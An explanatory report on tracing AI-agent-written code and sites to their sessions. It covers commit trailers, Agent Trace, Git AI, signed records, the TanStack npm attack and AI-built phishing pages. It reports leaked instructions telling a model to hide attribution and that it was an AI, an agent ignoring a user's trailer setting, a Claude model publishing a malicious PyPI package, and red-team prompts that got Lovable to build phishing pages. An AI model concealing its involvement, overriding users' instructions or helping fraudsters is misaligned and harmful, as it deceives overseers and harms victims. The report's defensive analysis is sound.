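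Anthropic's documentation doesn't settle this. If a user hasn't chosen whether Remote Control connects automatically, Claude Code follows the organisation's default or, if there is none, "Claude Code's current default", whose value Anthropic doesn't give. There are hints that this value changed. According to a copy of the April 2026 version of *Remote Control*, the feature started by default only on an explicit command. By November, Anthropic had added an exception for automatic connection and a warning that certain privacy settings stop sessions from connecting through Claude Code's own default. That warning would be unnecessary if the default were off for everybody.

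But "practically all sessions" is too broad. Remote Control doesn't work for people who use Claude through an API key or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It is also off for companies on Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it, and it is unavailable to organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement. The objection is most plausible for individual subscribers and for companies that have enabled the feature.

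While preparing the article, Cornelißen's team checked its own repositories and found 16 commits with Claude-Session trailers in one, four in a second and none in a third. The team had already uploaded all 20 to its shared repositories. Nobody had turned the links on or noticed them. The affected repositories were private, so the harm was small. Since people who write about AI tools for a living missed these links, many other teams probably have them without knowing it.

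Cornelißen objects to the default mainly because nobody can really take a commit back. Turning the setting off affects only future commits. Removing an old link means rewriting the project's history, which changes the ID of every later commit and forces collaborators to replace their copies. Even then, the link remains in forks and mirrors. Developers who work for clients also disclose in the client's repository that they used an AI tool, which may breach a contract. One commenter called the default a breach of European data protection law, although Cornelißen notes that this was a user's opinion, not a regulator's finding.

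Users also weren't sure what they were disclosing. One developer had to create a second account to test whether strangers could open the linked session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, they can't if the session was connected automatically. But even a link that strangers can't open could connect work that somebody had published under two different names, since two commits with the same link would indicate that they came from the same session.

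The first argument for the default is that session links help with code review. Crosley (2026), in *session is the commit message*, argues that Git records what changed while the agent's session records why, and that developers are throwing away the session, the more useful of the two. A reviewer who wonders why an agent deleted a security check can look in the session for the instruction that led to it. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* adds that when a change breaks something, knowing which session made it helps developers start looking for the cause. Cornelißen criticizes the default but agrees that an automatic trailer is a more reliable basis for counting agent-assisted changes than a voluntary remark in the message.

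These benefits depend heavily on the link being there before anyone needs it. People rarely turn on a tracing feature before an accident they don't expect, and nobody can add the link to a published commit without rewriting the repository's history. That is a good argument for having the link on by default, but not for adding it without telling users. Asking users the first time Claude Code commits in a repository would keep most of the benefit and address the complaint that they never agreed.

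Employers can decide centrally whether commit messages include session links, because Anthropic lets administrators enforce settings that individual users can't override. A company could require the links in its internal projects, where colleagues can ask each other for the log. Cornelißen recommends central control for companies that commit to clients' repositories.

### Commits with no trailer

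An agent's commit may have no trailer at all, often for defensible reasons. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) compares a commit to a signature on a contract, because whoever approves the change should answer for all of it. PHP Boy Scout therefore credits AI in documentation and removes the credit from commits. This is a stronger objection to Co-Authored-By than to a session link, which doesn't credit anyone or replace the human author. PeskyPotato mentions a compromise, an "Assisted-by" trailer for AI tools that leaves "Co-authored-by" for people. The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" format records the agent and the model version, but not the session.

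Other people have a practical reason to leave the trailer out. PeskyPotato wants commits to disclose AI use, partly to avoid projects that rely heavily on it. Readers who use trailers this way give contributors an incentive to remove them, and the most careless contributors have the strongest incentive.

Anthropic has omitted attribution too. On 31 March 2026 the company accidentally released about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, according to *Anthropic leak reveals Claude Code tracking user frustration and raises new questions*, an automated news summary. The code included a feature that removes references to Anthropic from work on public repositories. Its instructions told the model to leave out Co-Authored-By lines and not to mention that it was an AI. According to a comment in the code, the purpose was to protect internal information, such as the codenames of unreleased models.

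The feature seems to have been meant for Anthropic's own staff, because it checked the repository against a list of the company's internal ones. Ordinary customers' commits credited Claude Code by default, so the feature is not evidence that the tool hid its part in them. The motive for secrecy is understandable, but a project that asks contributors to disclose AI use would have received undisclosed AI work from Anthropic, whose own product normally discloses it.

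In *Agent CLI does not listen to attribution rules*, gregnazario complained that Cursor's command-line coding agent kept adding a trailer after the user had switched trailers off and told the agent not to write them. This is one person's report about one version. Still, trailers are a poor measure of how much code agents write, because one tool adds them after they are switched off, an editor credits Copilot for human work, and a company tells its agent to omit the credit.

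Searching for trailers is a poor way to measure how often agents' commits carry attribution, because every agent commit found that way has a trailer. An estimate also has to count the commits without trailers, and that data could come from providers' session logs or from a group of developers who agree to have their work recorded. Cornelißen's 20 commits aren't enough for an estimate, since the article doesn't give the number of agent commits that had no link.

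## Line-by-line records of agent-written code

A trailer applies to a whole commit, but a commit often contains work by several authors. Suppose Dana has Claude Code write a password-reset function, has Codex add error handling to the same file, corrects two lines by hand, and tells Claude Code to commit everything. The commit's link to the Claude Code session now also covers the lines that Codex and Dana wrote. If someone finds a security hole in one of Codex's lines, the link leads to the wrong session.

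*Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) reports a user study in which programmers had trouble telling AI-written code from their own. One participant found it "annoying" when an agent's new code was mixed with their own uncommitted work. When reviewing code, the same person didn't much care where it came from as long as it worked, but another participant thought the code's history would help a reviewer decide which parts to check more closely.

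Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Several tools now record that separately, line by line.

### The Agent Trace specification

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a common format for these records, *Agent Trace*, in January 2026. Every record has a version number, an ID, a timestamp and a list of files. It can also include the commit, the tool and any extra data a vendor wants to add. For each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed and the line ranges each one produced. It labels the contributor "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", where "mixed" means AI output that a human edited or human code that AI edited. Cursor doesn't specify how much editing turns "ai" into "mixed".

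An Agent Trace record can include a conversation's web address, which an investigator needs to find the session. Cognition (2026), a coding-agent company that backs the format, observed that every company in the industry had already invented such an address for its own product. But Agent Trace makes the address optional. Cursor's example of a minimal valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. A manager can use such records to count AI-written code, but they don't help an investigator find the session.

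Cursor excludes legal ownership, training data and code quality from the format's scope. It also leaves the harder problems to each tool, which must decide where to store the records and what to do when a rebase or merge replaces the commits the records refer to. The specification's formal rule for version numbers accepts "1.0" but rejects "0.1.0", the number in Cursor's own sample records.

### A ten-line function, edited and moved

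Here is an invented record for a ten-line function that Claude Code wrote for Dana:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "3f0c2b6e-5d1a-4c8e-9b7f-2a6d4e8c1f05",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-08T12:02:11Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "7c1e9a4" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/reset.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://claude.ai/code/session_EXAMPLE",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai",
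                       "model_id": "anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 21, "end_line": 30,
                   "content_hash": "murmur3:5ad10c3e" }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The line numbers refer to the file as of commit 7c1e9a4. To find out who wrote a line in today's version, a tool runs `blame` to get the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit. It then finds the range containing that number in the commit's record.

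Now Dana rewrites lines 24 to 26 and commits the change. For the other seven lines, `blame` still gives 7c1e9a4, and the record still gives the session. For the three rewritten lines, `blame` gives Dana's new commit, which may have no record. A tool could treat a missing record as a sign of human work, but code from an agent that doesn't write records would look the same.

Next, Dana moves the function to another file. By default, `blame` attributes all ten lines to the commit that moved them, so the connection to the session is lost. With the `-C` option, Git also checks whether lines came from another file and can usually trace them to their original commits.

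The content hash is meant for moves like this. A tool computes it only from the range's text, so it still matches if the function moves. But this hash covers all ten lines, and Dana has changed three of them, so it no longer matches. If Dana's editor had written a new record after the edit, with separate hashes for lines 21–23 and 27–30, a tool could still find those two pieces.

A matching hash would also be weak evidence if someone had tried to forge the match. Cursor's examples use MurmurHash, which is not designed to resist tampering, and the sample values are only eight characters long, so someone could construct different code with the same hash.

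Tools also differ on whether an edit like Dana's should break the link. *Tracybot* (2026) describes a VS Code extension that compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, the extension still attributes the block to the agent, so reformatting the code or renaming a variable doesn't mark it as human work. That is sensible for formatting, but a tiny edit can also reverse a security check. In a long block, such an edit would hardly change the score, and the extension would attribute a human's mistake to the agent. The threshold is adjustable, but BLEU only measures similarity in wording, so no setting can make it detect a change in meaning.

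### How Git AI records edits

Git AI is a free extension for Git. According to the project, it relies on agents to report what they wrote rather than trying to recognise AI-written code by its style. After an agent edits a file or runs a command, a hook (a small program that runs automatically at that point) saves a checkpoint of what changed since the previous one. Git AI marks each checkpoint as AI or human work, and anything Dana types between two agent runs counts as human.

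When Dana commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into one list and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. Part of a note in its documentation looks like this:

```
src/auth.ts
  session_1 1-8,10-21
  session_2 9,22-30
```

One session wrote most of the first 21 lines, and another wrote line 9 and the last nine lines. A trailer can't record which session wrote which lines. The rest of the note lists each session's agent and model, the person who ran it, and the transcript's address.

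The first version of Git AI, in July 2025, recorded only the agent and model. It added links to sessions later that year, but Cunniffe explains in *Shipping Message-level Attribution* that if a session wrote 10,000 lines, all of them pointed to the same transcript, and transcripts can run to tens of megabytes. Since version 1.4.0, each range of lines also points to the message that produced it.

Rebases are a problem because they replace commit IDs, and each note belongs to one ID. Git can copy notes to the new commits if the user changes a few settings, listed in *Using git notes for AI context*. But Git copies the note's text unchanged, so if the rebase puts five of a colleague's lines above Dana's function, the line numbers in the copied note are off by five.

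Git AI works out the new line numbers and writes a new note, usually within a tenth of a second. After a squash, it merges the old commits' notes, so the combined commit still shows which session wrote which lines. This fixes one of the worst problems with trailers. But a squash merge on GitHub's website runs on GitHub's servers, where an extension on Dana's laptop can't detect it. The Git AI project advises teams to add automated workflows to their repositories, presumably for this reason.

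Git AI still lists `git mv`, the command for moving or renaming a file, as a gap. In October 2025, the project also warned that pasted code lost its attribution and that formatting tools could cause AI code to be attributed to a human. So if Dana moved the function by cutting and pasting, the October 2025 version would probably have credited Dana with all ten lines. Git AI's blame command accepts all of Git's own options, so `-C` might still recover the session.

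### Where the transcripts are stored

A line record is most useful if somebody can read the session behind it. Git AI keeps transcripts out of the repository, and the note contains only a pointer to the transcript. According to the project's page, *git-ai*, a solo developer's transcripts are in a database on their own computer, while a team can use Git AI's cloud or its own server.

Entire, another tool that records agent sessions, stores the transcripts in the repository itself, on a separate branch called `entire/checkpoints/v1`. By default, Entire uploads this branch whenever the developer pushes code, so anyone can read the transcripts if the repository is public.

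That is risky because a transcript can contain anything the agent read, including passwords. Entire removes the secrets it recognises before it writes to the branch, but calls this "best-effort" and warns that temporary branches from a session may contain unredacted text. *Redact client secrets and shell-stdin literal transcripts* (peyton-alt, May 2026) proposed a fix for several gaps and noted that values labelled `GITHUB_CLIENT_SECRET` had been getting through. Once a secret is in a public branch, other people may have copies, so the owner has to replace it. Git AI's redaction can also miss secrets, but they stay in a private store, where the owner can delete them.

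Personal data is harder to filter than passwords, because a customer's name has no distinctive format. According to *Privacy and Redaction*, Entire filters credentials such as keys and tokens by default, but users have to add rules for personal data. If an agent reads a customer complaint while fixing a bug, the complaint may end up in every copy of the repository.

Git AI's notes contain personal data even without the transcript. The sample note includes the developer's name and email address, how many lines the agent added in each session and how many of those lines the developer accepted. Anyone who can fetch the notes could use them to compile statistics on a named colleague.

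The main weakness of keeping transcripts outside the repository is that links to them can break. If the only copies are on Dana's laptop and it breaks, the notes still show which session wrote line 9, but nobody can read that session. Access rules can also keep people from reading a transcript. In Git AI's team version, according to its *Changelog*, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it, so a colleague investigating a bug would need that person's help. By contrast, transcripts on Entire's branch last as long as the repository does, even if the company closes.

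Entire can also store the transcripts in a separate private repository. For a public project this is clearly better than the default, although the link to the transcripts breaks if somebody deletes that repository. The setting is normally part of the project's files, so anyone who forks the project inherits it. Without a safeguard, a volunteer's sessions would go to the original project's private repository. Entire therefore ignores the setting when it appears to come from somebody else.

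### Missing, edited and lost records

All of these records depend on the agent's software to report its edits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats counts of AI use based on commit markers as minimums, partly because they miss AI edits made inline in an editor and tools that leave no marker. Line records likewise miss any tool that doesn't report to them. Code that Dana pastes from a chatbot in a browser would normally count as human-written, because no agent reports it. An operator can also hide an agent's work by not installing the extension.

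Notes are also easy to change, and editing one doesn't change the commit ID. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, Spinellis suggests storing handwritten notes under the name "ai", which Git AI also uses for its notes. Anyone with write access could use the Git command for writing such notes to blame a colleague's session for a malicious line. Some tools, including agentdiff, sign their records so that such changes can be detected.

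Notes can also disappear by accident. The settings in *Using git notes for AI context* make Git overwrite the shared notes on every push, so one developer who hasn't fetched recently could erase everyone else's new notes. Git AI acknowledges that notes can conflict when hundreds of developers write them, and recommends its hosted store for large teams.

An ordinary clone of a repository doesn't include the notes, and the sample code on Git AI's project page fetches them separately after a clone. Git AI's *Agent Blame* says that attributions travel "through clones, forks, and mirrors". That may be true for people who have Git AI installed, but others get the code without its notes unless they fetch them separately. Entire's branch does come with an ordinary clone, because Git fetches all branches by default.

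Like commit messages, the notes and the branch stay in the repository when somebody compiles a program or publishes a website. But if the bank's fraud team got the operator's repository, line records might show which session wrote the few lines that send customers' passwords to the fraudster.

### Adoption and accuracy

On 22 November 2026, Agent Trace was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0. Its supporters include Cursor, Cognition, Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules, according to *Git AI*, an independent guide to the tool. In April the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess". Smaller projects such as vtcode and agentdiff have adopted it. According to its source code, agentdiff identifies each record by its own ID instead of the commit's so that the ID survives a rebase. A line of code doesn't contain that ID, so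 agentdiff still needs a way to get from the line to the record.

Git AI uses its own format, which other tools can read. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* claims that hundreds of engineering teams use it, including many in the Fortune 100. In September 2026, OpenAI hired the founders to work on Codex. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) says they will build tools that show businesses how well agents perform and what the businesses get for their spending. Git AI's website now describes it as part of OpenAI.

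This creates a conflict of interest, because businesses use Git AI to compare Codex with Claude Code, Cursor and other rivals. Git AI's cloud may also hold transcripts of sessions with those rival agents. Before the move, Cunniffe wrote that Git AI had made sure it had no right to use or sell customers' data. Customers may want to check whether their contracts still guarantee that. Teams that don't want to rely on OpenAI can keep using the open-source extension with their own transcript store.

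Research datasets suggest that session transcripts linked to commits are still rare. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SWE-chat, a dataset that links the two in 205 real repositories. Half of those repositories have eight sessions or fewer, and 57.1% have no commits attributed to AI, though some sessions may have produced nothing worth committing, or the attribution may have missed their work. AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by agents, covers 116,211 repositories but has no transcripts. Neither dataset is a census, so the difference in size is only a rough indication of how rare linked transcripts are.

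Under the question "How accurate is Git AI?", Git AI's website explains its method but gives no error rate. There is good reason to expect the method to work better than guessing from style, but the explanation doesn't show how often attribution goes wrong after a month of rebases, formatting and pasted code. To measure that, a tester could record developers' screens while they work with several agents, note who wrote each line, and compare those records with Git AI's notes after the code is merged.

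## Signed records for code and packages

A signature protects a trailer or a line record from later changes, but it helps an investigator only if they know who held the key and exactly what the key holder signed.

Suppose Dana turns the password-reset code into a package called reset-helper and publishes it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. An agent session writes the code, Dana commits it, a build service turns the commit into a package file, and npm publishes the file. Each of these four steps can produce a signature.

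| Stage | Who holds the key | What a valid signature establishes | Does it identify a session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The operator, the recording software's maker or the provider | The key holder produced this record | Yes |
| Commit | The developer, or GitHub for its cloud agent | The key holder signed these files and this message | Only if the message has a session link |
| Build | The build job, for a few minutes | A job with this workflow's identity signed for this file | No |
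| Published file | The registry | The registry published this file under this name and version | No |

Coding tools don't routinely sign transcripts. A provider could sign them, and Dana couldn't forge its signature. But the provider can vouch only for what its model wrote. Its only evidence of the results of commands run on Dana's computer is the text that Dana's software sent back.

Git can sign commits. The signature covers the whole commit, including any Claude-Session trailer, so Dana's commits can have the same protection against copied trailers as Copilot's. However, Dana's signature is poor evidence that Dana read the code, because an agent running on Dana's laptop can often sign with Dana's key. Dana could prevent this by using a hardware key that requires a touch for each signature, or by giving the agent its own key.

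The same problem affects agentdiff. Of the systems covered here, its signed records come closest to linking lines of code to a session, and each record can include the session's ID. The developer's private key is in a file in their home directory that only their account can read, but an agent normally runs under that same account. Signing is also optional, although a team can set a rule that rejects unsigned records.

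### How a build attestation works

Build attestations on npm combine three projects. in-toto defines the general form of the statement, which has a subject (one or more files, identified by hash) and a predicate (what the signer asserts about them). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds and a scale for how well a build service resists tampering. Sigstore provides the certificates and a public log of signatures.

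Here is a shortened, invented statement for Dana's package:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "pkg:npm/reset-helper@1.4.2",
    "digest": { "sha512": "EXAMPLE_HASH" }
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": { "workflow": {
        "repository": "github.com/dana-example/reset-helper",
        "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main" } },
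      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "digest": { "gitCommit": "7c1e9a4" } }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "github.com/actions/runner/github-hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "runs/EXAMPLE/attempts/1" }
    }
  }
}
```

A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, in this case to build and publish a release. When Dana starts it, the following happens:

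1. GitHub gives the job access to an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository, workflow and commit the job belongs to.
2. npm's publishing program, which runs inside the job, computes the package file's hash and writes the statement above.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to Dana's workflow. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
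4. The program signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. The program adds the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Anyone can search the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.
6. npm checks the attestation and publishes it with the package.

Someone who downloads the package can compute its hash, compare it with the subject, and check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. They also have to check that the repository is the one they expected, since anybody can get a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository.

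Because the key is short-lived, Dana has no long-term signing key to steal. But anyone who gets the token while it is valid can request a certificate from Fulcio in the workflow's name.

### From the package back to a session

Standard build provenance records a repository and a workflow, and on npm also the commit and the run. It does not by itself identify an agent session. But if an agent works inside the release workflow, the run's ID leads to a job log that may contain the agent's output.

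Otherwise an investigator has to find the session through the commit. The signed statement contains the commit's ID, and changing any session trailer in the commit would change that ID. But the trailer may point to the wrong session, because the commit behind a release often changes little more than the version number, while the package contains work from hundreds of earlier commits. To trace one harmful line, the investigator has to find it in the source and use `blame` to find the commit that introduced it, which may not have a link to a session.

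in-toto allows other predicates, so a coding tool could sign a statement with a commit as its subject and a session identifier in its predicate. SLSA's own rules for source code come fairly close. As SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains, its Source Track records how a commit entered a project, including whether the project's review requirements were met and which identities took part. Those identities would help an investigator find an account but not one of its sessions.

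### The IETF draft on signed session records

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for signing the session itself. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The record contains the user's messages, the model's replies, its reasoning where available, and each tool call with its result. It can also list the files and line ranges the session produced, much as Agent Trace does. By default, those ranges are hashed with SHA-256, which, unlike MurmurHash, is designed to resist deliberate forgery.

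The signed version consists of a protected header, the record, the signature, and an unprotected header. The signature covers only the protected header and the record. The unprotected header contains a summary with the session identifier, the agent's vendor and the start time, so that software can sort records without opening them. Anyone can change the identifier in that summary without invalidating the signature. A program that reads only the summary could therefore connect a genuine record to the wrong session. To avoid this, it needs to compare the identifier in the summary with the one inside the record.

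The record and its signature can also be stored separately, so Dana could publish the signature with the package and keep the transcript private until an investigator had a good reason to see it. The summary would still reveal the session identifier and the time, which Birkholz and colleagues list as a privacy risk.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and their draft allows signing only at defined checkpoints or after the session ends. In a session that runs all day, somebody could have hours to edit the record. An agent that controls its own recording can also leave things out or make them up. The format therefore has a separate field for the recording software, so readers can judge whether it was independent of the agent. The signer also supplies the timestamps and can backdate them, unless an outside timestamp service or a public log confirms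 the time.

The proposal's supporters now claim less about what a signature proves. IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, the slides for a March 2026 meeting, promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". By July, the slides in IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* correctly stated that a signature proves who signed the record and "not the truth of the contents".

The draft is at an early stage. In slides for a 16 March session on where new IETF proposals belong, Birkholz and colleagues asked for a new working group or a place in an existing one called vCon. The vCon group, which is developing a standard container for recorded conversations such as calls to a contact centre, discussed the proposal on 22 July as a possible extension. According to the minutes, IETF (2026), one participant, Jonathan Rosenberg, strongly supported the work and suggested adding agent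 sessions to the group's remit once it had met its current milestones. The minutes record no decision to adopt the draft. A second version followed on 31 August, still labelled with Birkholz's name, as IETF drafts are until a working group adopts them. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them.

The first version of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) based its format on 1,452 sessions of five coding agents fixing security bugs. Birkholz and Heldt had tested signing with one type of key. No software yet produced the list of files and lines that an investigator would need to trace code to a session. Cursor's logs had no session identifiers, so the conversion program generated its own. A signature would protect such an identifier from later changes, but Cursor could not look it up in its own records.

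A companion IETF draft would put the session record into a vCon container and attach the files the agent changed. A signature on the whole container would cover both the session record and the exact contents of the files.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) offers a rival format in which each entry in the session log depends on a hash of the one before, and a signature covers the whole chain. An outsider can't remove or reorder entries without detection, but the key holder can, by rebuilding the chain and signing it again. The bundle also includes the program for checking it, which is convenient, but recipients are safer using their own copy because a forger could include a program that approves everything.

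### Copying an identifier to another file

Suppose one of Dana's sessions wrote `date.js`, a harmless file that formats dates. A record next to the file contains the session identifier. An attacker writes `steal.js`, which copies people's login tokens, and puts a copy of Dana's record next to it so that her session appears to have written `steal.js`.

The table shows what a program that checks the record would decide under three designs. The last two rows are for slightly altered copies of Dana's own file.

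| File presented with Dana's record | Identifier, unsigned | Signature over the identifier | Signature over the identifier and the file's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `date.js`, unchanged | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `steal.js` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `date.js`, minified | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| `date.js`, one character changed | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

If the identifier is unsigned, the program can confirm only that the session exists, so a genuine identifier copied by an attacker passes the check. Signing the identifier alone doesn't help because, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, the attacker can copy the signature along with it.

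The third design stops the attacker. The program computes the hash of `steal.js`, finds that it differs from the signed hash, and rejects the file. If the attacker puts the hash of `steal.js` into the record, the signature is no longer valid. The attacker could sign a new record with their own key, and that signature would be valid, so the program must also check that the key belongs to the expected signer.

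But the third design also rejects harmless copies of Dana's file. Minifying means removing spaces and shortening names so that a file loads faster. These two lines do the same thing:

```javascript
function day(d) { return d.toISOString().slice(0, 10); }
function day(d){return d.toISOString().slice(0,10)}
```

Their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too. Deleting a single space would have been enough to change the hash. A rejection therefore means only that these are not the bytes Dana's session signed for. The program can't tell whether an attack or an ordinary build tool caused the difference. If most rejections turn out to be harmless, people will start to ignore them.

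Signing again after each change is better than using a looser hash, which would let small harmful edits through, as Tracybot's similarity score does. The session's signature could cover the source file, and Dana's could cover the commit that contains it. The build attestation then connects that commit to the hash of the finished package, including any minified files. An investigator can follow these links backwards as long as none is missing. The links usually end when a web developer installs the package and merges it with fifty others into one file for a website, because few people sign that step.

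### The TanStack packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 versions in six minutes. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespaces of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. All of the malicious TanStack versions had valid build provenance.

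The attackers didn't break the cryptography or steal a long-term key. According to SLSA, they combined three weaknesses:

- TanStack had a workflow that checked the size of proposed changes. It ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the trusted repository's permissions, so the attackers opened a pull request containing their own code.
- That code put malicious files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub's workflows share to save time. TanStack's release workflow later loaded the same cache.
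- The malicious code was now running inside the release job. It read the job's identity token from the computer's memory and used it to sign and publish packages directly, bypassing the release workflow's own publishing step.

The resulting attestations correctly listed GitHub's build service, the repository TanStack/router, and the workflow `release.yml` on the main branch. The signature did not show that TanStack had intended to publish those files, or that the files' contents came from TanStack's source code. A user who checked that the package came from the expected repository and workflow would have accepted it.

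Several reports said the packages met SLSA Build Level 3, which would make the attack look like a failure of SLSA's strongest build guarantee. SLSA says npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build can't poison another's cache and that a build can't reach the signing secrets, and the attack depended on doing both. SLSA's argument is therefore sound, although it has an interest in defending its own standard. Still, many users could reasonably have assumed that a valid attestation guaranteed more than Level 2 does. Level 3 also wouldn't have helped if the attackers had got their code into the source itself, because a secure build service will still build malicious source code.

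The one visible anomaly was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because the workflow's own tests had found a problem. A failed run shouldn't publish anything, and SLSA argues that an alert for failed runs that did would have detected the attack within minutes. All 84 versions were out in six minutes, so the alert would probably have come too late to stop the publishing, but it could have shortened the time in which people installed them.

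### How provenance narrows an investigation

The attackers may have had nothing to do with AI agents, but the case shows how an investigator could blame the wrong session. Suppose the commit named in one of those attestations had a Claude-Session trailer. An investigator could follow the validly signed attestation from the package to the commit, then follow the trailer to a session that didn't write the malware. The malicious code came from the cache, which the commit history doesn't record.

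Rebuilding the package is one way to avoid this mistake. If an independent party builds the same commit on a clean system and gets a different file, the difference probably came from the build rather than from the sessions that wrote the source. If the files match, the harmful code is in the source or in something the build normally includes, and it makes sense to look for the commit and its session. This works only when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes, and many packages' builds are not.

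Valid provenance on a malicious package is still useful to an investigator because it rules out some common explanations, such as an impostor package built from another repository, or someone publishing from their own computer with a maintainer's stolen npm password. The investigator can concentrate on whatever could have influenced a single workflow run, namely the source, the workflow file, the dependencies and the cache. In the TanStack case, the investigator would get to two failed runs, then to the cache they had loaded, and then to the pull request that had poisoned it. That pull request belongs to a GitHub account, which GitHub has records about. Without provenance, the investigator would have had to consider every person and computer able to publish the 42 packages.

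Provenance narrows the search much less when the attacker owns the repository. The Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI used an account with a disposable email address. If PyPI had required build provenance, an agent in that position could have opened a new code-hosting account, built the package there and obtained a valid attestation. The attestation would have led investigators to the new repository. Its host might have had a network address or the time of the upload, but investigators would still have needed the AI provider's logs to find the session.

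## Websites made with AI site builders

An AI site builder turns a typed description into a working website and usually hosts it. Two of the best known are Lovable and v0, which belongs to the hosting company Vercel. A site builder may hold the prompts, the code and the published site, along with the customer's account, whereas for software packages the prompts, code and published file are usually held by different companies. If a site builder made the fake bank login page and still hosts it, the fraud team can report the page to the builder, which can look up the session that produced it.

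### Phishing pages from Lovable and v0

Phishing means tricking people into giving away passwords or card details, often with a copy of a familiar login page. In April 2025 the security company Guardio tested how far ChatGPT, Claude and the site builder Lovable would help a beginner do this (Guardio Labs, *VibeScamming*, 2025). The testers used a fixed series of prompts, beginning with a request for text messages that lead people to a fake Microsoft login page. When a tool refused, they tried excuses, such as claiming to be ethical hackers. ChatGPT and Claude refused the first request, but Lovable built the page at once and put it online at an address resembling Microsoft's.

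Guardio scored AI tools on how well they resist abuse, with 10 the most resistant, and gave ChatGPT 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8, according to the AI Incident Database. The comparison is a little unfair to Lovable because Guardio gave tools worse scores for making hosting easy, and hosting is part of what Lovable sells, though a fraudster would also find it useful.

Proofpoint, which filters email for businesses, reports in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses a month since February 2025. In one campaign that February, attackers sent hundreds of thousands of messages to more than 5,000 organisations. The campaign's Lovable pages showed a simple maths test, like those websites use to keep out bots, and sent anyone who solved it to a fake Microsoft login page.

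Bordjiba and De la Hoz of the identity company Okta found fraudsters using v0 to copy the sign-in pages of several brands, including an Okta customer (*Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, 2025). Making such a page took as little as 30 seconds, according to Axios (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025).

Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* describes one unnamed builder whose abuse reports rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 by October. On a second platform, attacks involving AI tools rose in about a year from roughly 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. Both platforms probably gained many customers over the same period, so these figures don't show that a larger share of their sites is malicious.

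Fraudsters have long rented ready-made phishing kits, and police can trace the monthly payments. Most AI site builders, by contrast, have a generous free tier, and some ask only for an email address, according to Netcraft. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that published sites without checking an email address or a phone number. An investigator may therefore find the right account quickly but learn almost nothing about the person using it.

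### Traces that connect a page to its project

The page's address is the best trace. By default, Lovable publishes each project at its own subdomain, such as `your-app.lovable.app`. Lovable controls every address under lovable.app, so a page at one of them must come from the project assigned to that address. If the author moves the site by changing its subdomain, a report that gives the old address is useful only if Lovable keeps a history of addresses.

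Paying customers can use their own domain while Lovable still hosts the site. The address then no longer shows the builder, and Netcraft notes that an AI-made site without the builder's subdomain can look like any other. An investigator can still check the domain's public DNS records, which direct visitors to a server and often reveal the host.

A vercel.app address is weaker evidence, because developers also use Vercel to host sites they wrote without v0. Trend Micro, another security company, counted 52 sites with fake bot tests on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify. It counted by host, so the figures don't show how many of the 52 Vercel sites were made with v0.

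Traces inside the page are easier to remove or fake. Lovable puts an "Edit with Lovable" badge on sites from free accounts, and paying customers can remove it. Replit, another builder, offers an optional badge that links to the app's public cover page. The badge takes one line of code to add, so a fraudster could paste somebody else's into a fake page. A page may also have a generator tag, a hidden line that names the software that made it. In Next.js (2026), a popular web framework, developers set a page's metadata in their own code, so they can make this tag say whatever they like.

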